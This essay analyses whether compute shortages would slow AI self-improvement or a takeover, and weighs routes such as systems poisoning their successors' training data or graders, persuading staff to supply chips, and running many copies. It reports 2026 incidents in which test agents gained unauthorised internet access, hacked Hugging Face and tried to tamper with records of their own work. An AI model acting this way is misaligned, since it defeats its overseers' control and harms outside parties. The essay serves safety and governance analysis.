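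At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. An AI system of this quality with one ten-thousandth of that compute would have roughly 170 chips for everything it did. It could still generate 10^9 tokens a day, enough for 2,000 researcher-equivalents, which is about the size of a large laboratory's research staff.

But it would have only one ten-thousandth of the laboratory's experiment compute. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with an exponent of two-thirds on compute, its pace relative to a laboratory with 2,000 human researchers is

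(1/10,000)^(2/3) × 1^(1/3) ≈ 1/460

With an exponent of 0.1 instead, the pace is (1/10,000)^0.1, or about 40%. The table also includes some of the exponents from earlier sections. All these numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort.

| Exponent on experiment compute | Basis | Pace relative to the laboratory | Time needed for one year of the laboratory's progress |
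|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Spending shares at OpenAI | 1/460 | 460 years |
| 0.59 | What OpenAI's staff would give up to keep their agents | 1/230 | 230 years |
| 0.45 | Greenblatt's formula | 1/63 | 63 years |
| 0.25 | Yudkowsky's guess, applied to experiments | 1/10 | 10 years |
| 0.10 | Research that needs few experiments | 40% | 2.5 years |

The system has the same number of researchers in the first and last rows, so the difference between them comes entirely from how much the missing experiments matter. With an exponent of two-thirds, self-improvement is too slow for the system to compete, but with an exponent of 0.1 it is a serious competitor even with only 170 chips.

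A more talented system would narrow the gap, but how much talent it needs also depends on the exponent. To match the laboratory at an exponent of 0.1, it would need to supply nearly three times the research labour of 2,000 ordinary researchers. At an exponent of two-thirds, it would need to supply 100 million times their labour, which is far beyond a system that is merely much better than people.

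The system's pace varies proportionally less than its number of researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, so the system might have anywhere from 200 to 20,000 researcher-equivalents. With an exponent of two-thirds, its pace would range only from about 1/1,000 to 1/215 of the laboratory's. With an exponent of 0.1, it would range from 5% of the laboratory's pace to more than three times that pace.

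The formula may overstate how fast the small system could improve itself. Its exponents describe companies with plenty of chips, and applying them to a system with a ten-thousandth of the compute is a huge extrapolation. If the elasticity of substitution is a little below 1, there is also a limit to how much extra labour can speed up progress. In Forethought's example, unlimited labour speeds up a laboratory about 30-fold, which implies that unlimited labour with a ten-thousandth of the experiments would reach only about 1/310 of the laboratory's present pace.

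However, the budget is based on the assumption that the small system needs the same experiments as the laboratory. The system might instead choose research that suits 170 chips, such as making existing code run faster or finding better ways to prompt and organise copies of itself. Such work would go quickly at first, because checking each idea takes little compute. It is uncertain whether this would make the system much more capable, since the gains from this kind of work tend to have natural limits.

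The laboratory in this comparison employs only people. If it also ran AI researchers, it would do 10,000 times as much thinking and run 10,000 times as many experiments as the small system. Under constant returns, its research input would be 10,000 times as large whatever the exponent. But extra researchers get in each other's way, so its lead in speed would be smaller, perhaps 100-fold. A small system could still become dangerous without catching up, but it would be unlikely to outpace a laboratory that used equally good AI.

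*Why AI may not foom* also ties self-improvement closely to hardware. In its model, an AI system with twice the hardware finds improvements twice as fast, so one left with a ten-thousandth of its hardware slows down 10,000-fold. Yudkowsky guesses that the same system would slow down only tenfold. Neither figure is based on data. The post also measures software quality in years of past research, which leads it to suggest that a system as clever as all the world's AI researchers together would need more than fifty years to double the quality of its software. That now looks far too slow, because algorithmic efficiency seems to double within months.

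### Training a successor

The budget covers only the search for better methods. To benefit fully from them, the system has to train a successor. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 imply that its training took at least 86 million chip-hours. If those chips were roughly equivalent to H100s, a system with 170 H100s would need about 58 years to match that run, even if it stopped all its other work. Training an expert-level AI researcher would probably take a larger run than GPT-4.5 did.

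If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a system would finish soonest by waiting almost four years and then training for eleven months. This would take a little under five years in total, instead of 58. If the compute needed falls by a factor of ten each year, as Ho now guesses, the system could finish in about two and a half years.

However, these savings mostly have to come from other people's research, because at 1/460 of a laboratory's pace, the small system would need centuries to make one year's worth by itself. It also has to find out about the new methods, which companies increasingly keep secret. The leading companies also keep increasing their training compute, so after five years the system's model would only match one that they had surpassed long before.

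Upgrades need far fewer resources if the system can build on an existing model. Forethought estimates that training a new frontier model takes about three months, while fine-tuning takes days to months. The system could also write better tools for itself without any training. But fine-tuning requires access to the model's trained parameters and permission to change them, and a system that can only send and receive text has neither. Yudkowsky pictured a program that could edit its own code, but a modern model's abilities are mostly stored in its parameters, which are billions of numbers that its owner controls.

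In the longer run, much depends on how much more efficient training could become. Forethought guesses that the first AI system to match top human experts might take 10^29 operations to train, whereas a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. If training runs at 30% of that speed, 170 H100s would need about 62,000 years to do 10^29 operations, but only seven and a half months to do 10^24. Forethought thinks software might eventually become ten million times as efficient as human learning, though this estimate is very uncertain.

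There seems to be no physical reason why a small cluster couldn't train a very capable system, but finding out how may take large experiments. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that it won't. He expects that large language models will never reach superintelligence, and that researchers will instead discover a fairly simple learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could both train and run such a system at human level. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take 0 to 30 person-years of research, even if the system did not improve itself.

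If Byrnes is right, the compute argument fails completely. Somebody with 170 chips could train well over a hundred full-size systems at once, so experiments would no longer be scarce and nobody would need to extrapolate from small models to large ones.

The brain is good evidence that such efficient learning is possible, but not that it is easy to find. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers have worked on the problem for decades, but replies that simple inventions can go unnoticed for a long time, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example. His figure for compute depends on his view of what the brain calculates, a question on which neuroscientists disagree. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of progress in methods helped small training runs far less than large ones, which also gives his view little support. Byrnes could answer that this was progress within the wrong approach,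 and the historical record doesn't rule that out.

### How quickly the hardware could grow

If a small budget isn't enough, the system needs more chips, and even people with a lot of money can't increase the supply quickly. Forethought describes a delay at each stage. After someone designs a better chip, manufacturers need many months to add the new technology to their factories and produce a stock of chips. New factories take years to build. Data centres then need buildings, cooling and electricity.

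An AI system could help shorten these delays, for example by designing chips that existing factories can make without new equipment. But it can't speed up construction just by thinking harder, and factories have to keep running while their owners modify them.

The leading developers' spending on compute is growing about threefold to fourfold a year. Even if the small system's share of 170 chips grew at the same rate, it would take between six and a half and eight and a half years to reach the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Existing chips could change hands much faster than manufacturers produce new ones, so who owns them matters most for a system that needs to grow quickly.

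The more hardware an AI system needs to improve itself, the more people and governments have to cooperate with it. A few companies own most of the largest clusters. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta run their own huge data centres, while even OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use. Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to start in the United States and to concentrate power among whoever owns the AI chips and algorithms. If better chips were needed too, the companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that control parts of the chip supply chain would also have influence. If the world had to build many more factories, countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, would matter more.

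They would also find it hard to overlook a very large project. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes use. It needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, and usually planning permission. Its cooling equipment is visible from the air, and outside researchers can estimate the capacity of such sites, as Epoch AI has done for Huawei's in Inner Mongolia.

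A cluster of 170 chips needs about 240 kilowatts and fits in an ordinary server room. Monitoring large sites would therefore probably miss research that needs few experiments, although it is a good way to notice a frontier-scale training run. Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI he describes is known, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing what happens in every giant data centre would then, in his view, help governments only a little.

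## Would a compute bottleneck prevent a takeover or only change its route?

An AI system that can't improve itself quickly on a small cluster might still take part in a takeover. It may not need its own cluster if it already runs on its developer's chips, and it may be dangerous without improving further. People might also give it more hardware, knowingly or not. A shortage of compute would slow some of these routes a lot and others hardly at all.

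### Influence from inside the laboratory

The small system in the resource budget had 170 chips because nobody gave it more. But the AI systems best able to improve AI will probably be the ones leading developers use for that work. Like the small system, they own nothing, but they already run on some of the world's largest clusters. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI systems at Anthropic completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

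Such a system could gain influence without escaping. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, whose aims differ from what their developers intended, could "poison" the development of their successors. For example, a system might pass on its own aims through the training data it selects or the program it writes to grade a new model's answers. It would need no extra chips, because the company would be paying for a training run it had planned anyway.

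A shortage of compute gives some protection even here. If AI labour is plentiful but chips for experiments are scarce, somebody has to decide which experiments to run, and the company can use some of that labour to check the proposals. Any hidden change would also have to survive later training and the developer's tests. Even if it did, the company's chips and methods would limit the successor's capabilities, and the successor would arrive on the company's schedule.

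These checks weaken as AI systems do more of the work, partly because a system may be checking a proposal written by a copy of itself. Chan and colleagues add that people who are less involved in research may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

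A compute bottleneck therefore offers little protection against a system that works inside a leading laboratory. It would limit how fast the system's successors improve, but would do much less to stop the system from influencing what they try to do.

### Many copies without an explosion

Takeover may not require an intelligence explosion. Many copies of a system that matched the best human experts at hacking, planning and persuasion could be dangerous, even if nobody built a better one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers, so 1% of that capacity would be equivalent to 200,000.

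The number of near-frontier AI systems that companies can run could grow 25-fold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold each year and that the systems become about ten times as efficient to run each year. At that rate, OpenAI's 20 million systems would become 500 million after one year and 12.5 billion after two. Most of those systems would be serving customers, and the efficiency estimate, which is based on falling prices, may be too high.

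On this route, a compute bottleneck could make things worse. Companies that need huge clusters for training and experiments will build them, and can later use the same chips to run copies of an AI system. Suppose scarce compute delays the first expert-level system by three years, while the compute for running such systems grows 2.5-fold a year. Almost 16 times as much hardware would then be ready for the system when it arrived as without the delay. Shulman and Sandberg worried about this kind of computing overhang, although here the delay comes from a shortage of chips for research instead of a missing insight.

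The copies might not need many experiments either. Trying to break into a computer or persuade an official takes little compute and gives quick feedback. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general. They see this as hopeful because society would have more time to respond, but it also means a dangerous skill could arrive early.

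Having many copies does not by itself give AI systems power, though. Each copy runs because someone started it for a purpose, and people still control armies, courts and power stations. In Liron Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the security entrepreneur Zack Korman says that people could easily defeat "a country of Einsteins in a data center". Shapira, the host, thinks that a billion such minds working at ten times human speed could take over the world. Nobody knows how to calculate the number and speed, between these two cases, at which the danger would start.

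Wide deployment could give AI systems power without any attack. If companies, governments and armies kept handing over decisions because AI made them better or faster, people might find it hard to take those decisions back. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. This is a better reason to expect a slow handover than a shortage of chips is. A company can start another thousand copies of an AI system in minutes, but it needs much longer to change its contracts, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators. Competition could shorten that time because, as Christiano points out, avoiding AI systems while rivals use them is also risky.

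### Money, persuasion and allies

A system outside a large laboratory could try to earn the money for more hardware. The table shows what it would pay at an illustrative price of $3 an hour to rent an H100 chip.

| Compute | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 170 chips for a year | 1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| A training run like GPT-4.5's, at the low estimate | 86 million | $260 million |
| 1% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, for a year | 149 million | $450 million |
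| All of those chips for a year | 15 billion | $45 billion |

A successful online business or fraud could pay to rent the 170 chips in the first row. Those chips could run about 2,000 researcher-equivalents, at a little over $2,000 a year for each researcher-equivalent. If customers paid $10,000 a year for the work of each one, the system would earn $20 million a year, enough to rent more than four times as many chips.

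But those profits probably wouldn't last. Anyone else with chips and a similar model could offer the same work, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of chip time. To keep earning more than it spent on chips, the system would need a skill that other AI systems lacked, or have to steal. It would also need somebody to open accounts and sign contracts, and it would have to compete for chips with companies that reserve theirs more than a year ahead.

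Persuasion could get the system much more compute. If a manager at a company like OpenAI moved 1% of the chips to a project that the system favoured, the project would get compute worth $450 million a year without the system earning anything. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news report, describes Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems first take control of one company, then spread over the internet to other organisations and win people over to their side. People could help without wanting a takeover, perhaps because they want a profitable product or believe that the system's advice is good.

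But everyone the system approaches could refuse or report it. In Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan argues more optimistically that no single AI can take control of the future because someone has to pay for every data centre, and he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". The people who pay do limit what an AI system can get, but not reliably unless they know what they are paying for. They also have a reason to keep a profitable system running. In an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that a company whose systems had come under AI control might not be able to afford to undo the damage.

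### When less hardware is enough

Scarce compute protects people only while dangerous abilities require a lot of it. As the calculation for GPT-4.5 showed, in two and a half to five years better methods could allow 170 chips to match a training run of that size.

IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* gives the usual reply that people with more compute also benefit from better methods. DeepSeek-V3 matched the performance of GPT-4 in late 2024 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, but other companies used similar gains to train larger models. A small cluster would therefore still be well behind the large ones.

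Whether that lead keeps people safe depends on the kind of threat. In cybersecurity, defenders can use better AI to find and repair weaknesses, so attack and defence can speed up together, although Chan and colleagues note that slow organisations may still hold defenders back. Biology is more worrying. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. An outdated system that was still able to design a virus could therefore do terrible harm even if its opponents had far better AI.

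Harm alone would not be a takeover, which also requires lasting control. It would be hard for a small system to keep control if people had stronger AI systems they could trust. This argument fails if the stronger systems share the small system's aims or are misaligned in some other way.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available and conclude that society shouldn't rely on restricting them. They recommend better monitoring and control of AI systems, stronger defences for critical infrastructure, and more work on limiting the harm when defences fail, which they consider the most neglected approach. Their argument concerns misuse by people at least as much as takeover, but these measures would help with both.

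### The incidents of 2026

AI agents have already reached outside systems from inside their developers' tests. In the best-documented case, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents hacking tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the case for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

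These agents had no money, property or authority, but they didn't need to buy compute because OpenAI had already supplied it for the tests. Owning the chips didn't guarantee a quick end to the hack, which went on for several days. The incident is good evidence that a system can start without power and still get access that its owner never meant to give it.

In Anthropic's cases, the models got much of their access through human error. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released versions, as is normal in such tests. Better procedures would prevent some of these incidents, but the researchers Axios cites doubt that security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable.

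None of these accounts describes an agent that trained a successor or changed its own parameters. OpenAI's agents pursued high scores, and working together let them do things that would have been harder for one agent, but the underlying models stayed the same. The incidents therefore support the worries about many copies and about systems that already have access to a developer's chips, but they provide almost no evidence about how fast an AI system could improve itself.

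Christiano thinks the Hugging Face case followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) says the main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those differences are large, and Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, lists several ways a similar incident with a more capable model could end well. The system might stop seeking control once it got its reward, or decide the plan was too risky. People might also notice before the damage became too hard to repair.

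### What scarce compute gives people

A compute bottleneck mainly gives people time. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that software improvements alone can keep AI progress accelerating, and about 90% if AI systems also design and build chips. Both figures are rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They imply a chance of about 40% that progress accelerates only once AI has improved hardware too. In the slowest version, progress would start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 but could eventually double every few months or faster.

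*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates why decision-makers need time with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours if twentieth-century events had moved ten times as fast. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the negotiators had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. A slower rise in AI capabilities would give governments more chances to learn from their mistakes and more time for safeguards that Chan and colleagues say can take years to set up.

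Scarce compute also gives governments something to control, because they can inspect a data centre or stop a shipment of chips but can't confiscate an idea that has spread through papers and gossip. IAPS estimates that about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity is in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

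Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to use this control. Governments could increase their oversight of data centres where AI systems do AI research, and agree with the operators on how to respond to incidents. These responses could include pausing particular research workloads, for which Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence*. Governments could also require companies to keep some AI researchers on isolated networks, or place inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States already does at nuclear power plants.

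Better reporting would help as well. Chan and colleagues find that current rules don't adequately cover AI research inside companies. They want companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. These figures could show whether compute is a bottleneck. A government could also use them to notice that a company was expanding its AI workforce much faster than its ability to supervise it.

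Daniel Kokotajlo's "Plan A" would go further, with a verified agreement between the United States and China. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the agreement would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions so that superintelligence arrived around 2040. Data centres that train frontier models would have to publish their research, while those serving customers could remain private. If the deal broke down, the rival country could destroy chips added since the agreement began, using kill switches or other means. Such a plan would work much better if dangerous progress needs large clusters than if a few hundred chips are enough.

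Any plan that relies on slowing down AI progress is vulnerable to theft. In an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a very capable system, and American companies would find it much harder to pause. A compute bottleneck would only partly reduce this risk. The thief would lack the chips to improve the model as fast as its original owner could, but would avoid the expense of training it and would need far fewer chips to run it than to train it.

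These measures work only if somebody uses them in time. Korman expects AI failures to do limited damage at first, giving people chances to respond. He suggests that another company might alert OpenAI, and that the US president could order drone strikes if OpenAI could no longer stop its own systems. Shapira answers that he can't see anyone who holds a "big red button" for all the AI companies. Christiano worries that AI systems could disrupt the coordination needed for a shutdown. A compute bottleneck makes it more likely that people will have a way to shut the systems down, but they would still have to agree to use it.

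### Power for whoever owns the chips

Compute also gives its owners power over other people. If compute limits AI progress, whoever has the most chips can build better AI systems than anyone else and run more of them. Even perfectly obedient systems might help their owners seize power.

Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. AI systems could do much of these people's work without refusing. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could leave a would-be ruler needing fewer people's cooperation. They cite *AI-enabled coups* (2025), in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power.

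Concentrated ownership also weakens the protection against takeover by AI systems themselves. A system that needs an enormous amount of compute has to depend on people, but there may be few of them if three companies own most of the compute. The system would only need to deceive the leaders of one company or compromise the systems they rely on.

If progress requires new chips or factories, the countries that supply them gain influence too. But Forethought adds that a long industrial expansion might favour authoritarian countries, which face fewer legal obstacles to building quickly. So a tight compute bottleneck could spread power across more countries and still leave each country's share with a small group.

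*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Plan A would also let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities. Spreading out AI capabilities makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives inspectors more sites to watch and creates more laboratories where a misaligned system could get out of control.

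Governments could abuse their powers over compute too. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed rule that lets a government slow every company except one it favours. They also warn that a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may threaten or attack it first. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to behave like earlier technologies. This objection is strongest against permanent, centralised control of chips and much weaker against requirements to report what AI systems do inside laboratories.

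### How likely people think a takeover is

Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be about even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he stresses that any number is a subjective opinion. He hopes that precautions will make the chance much lower.

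His estimates have risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By November, he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also raised, from 50% to about two-thirds, his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating, though he had little confidence in the data.

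He doesn't expect a compute bottleneck to prevent the danger. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and faces more compute bottlenecks, but he points to METR's findings at Anthropic, where progress sped up despite them, and he sees no evidence of a slowdown within four years. Because Anthropic kept adding chips, the findings support his worry about systems inside large laboratories much better than a worry about a lone system with a small cluster.

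Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take self-improvement seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against full automation today, but weaker evidence about AI systems that assist human researchers or models that companies haven't released. They disagree with Christiano mainly about what happens after AI becomes very capable. They expect institutions to slow its effects and want to strengthen those institutions, while he fears that AI systems could overpower them.

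In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Yet they agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge and that even the lower one is high enough to require a plan.
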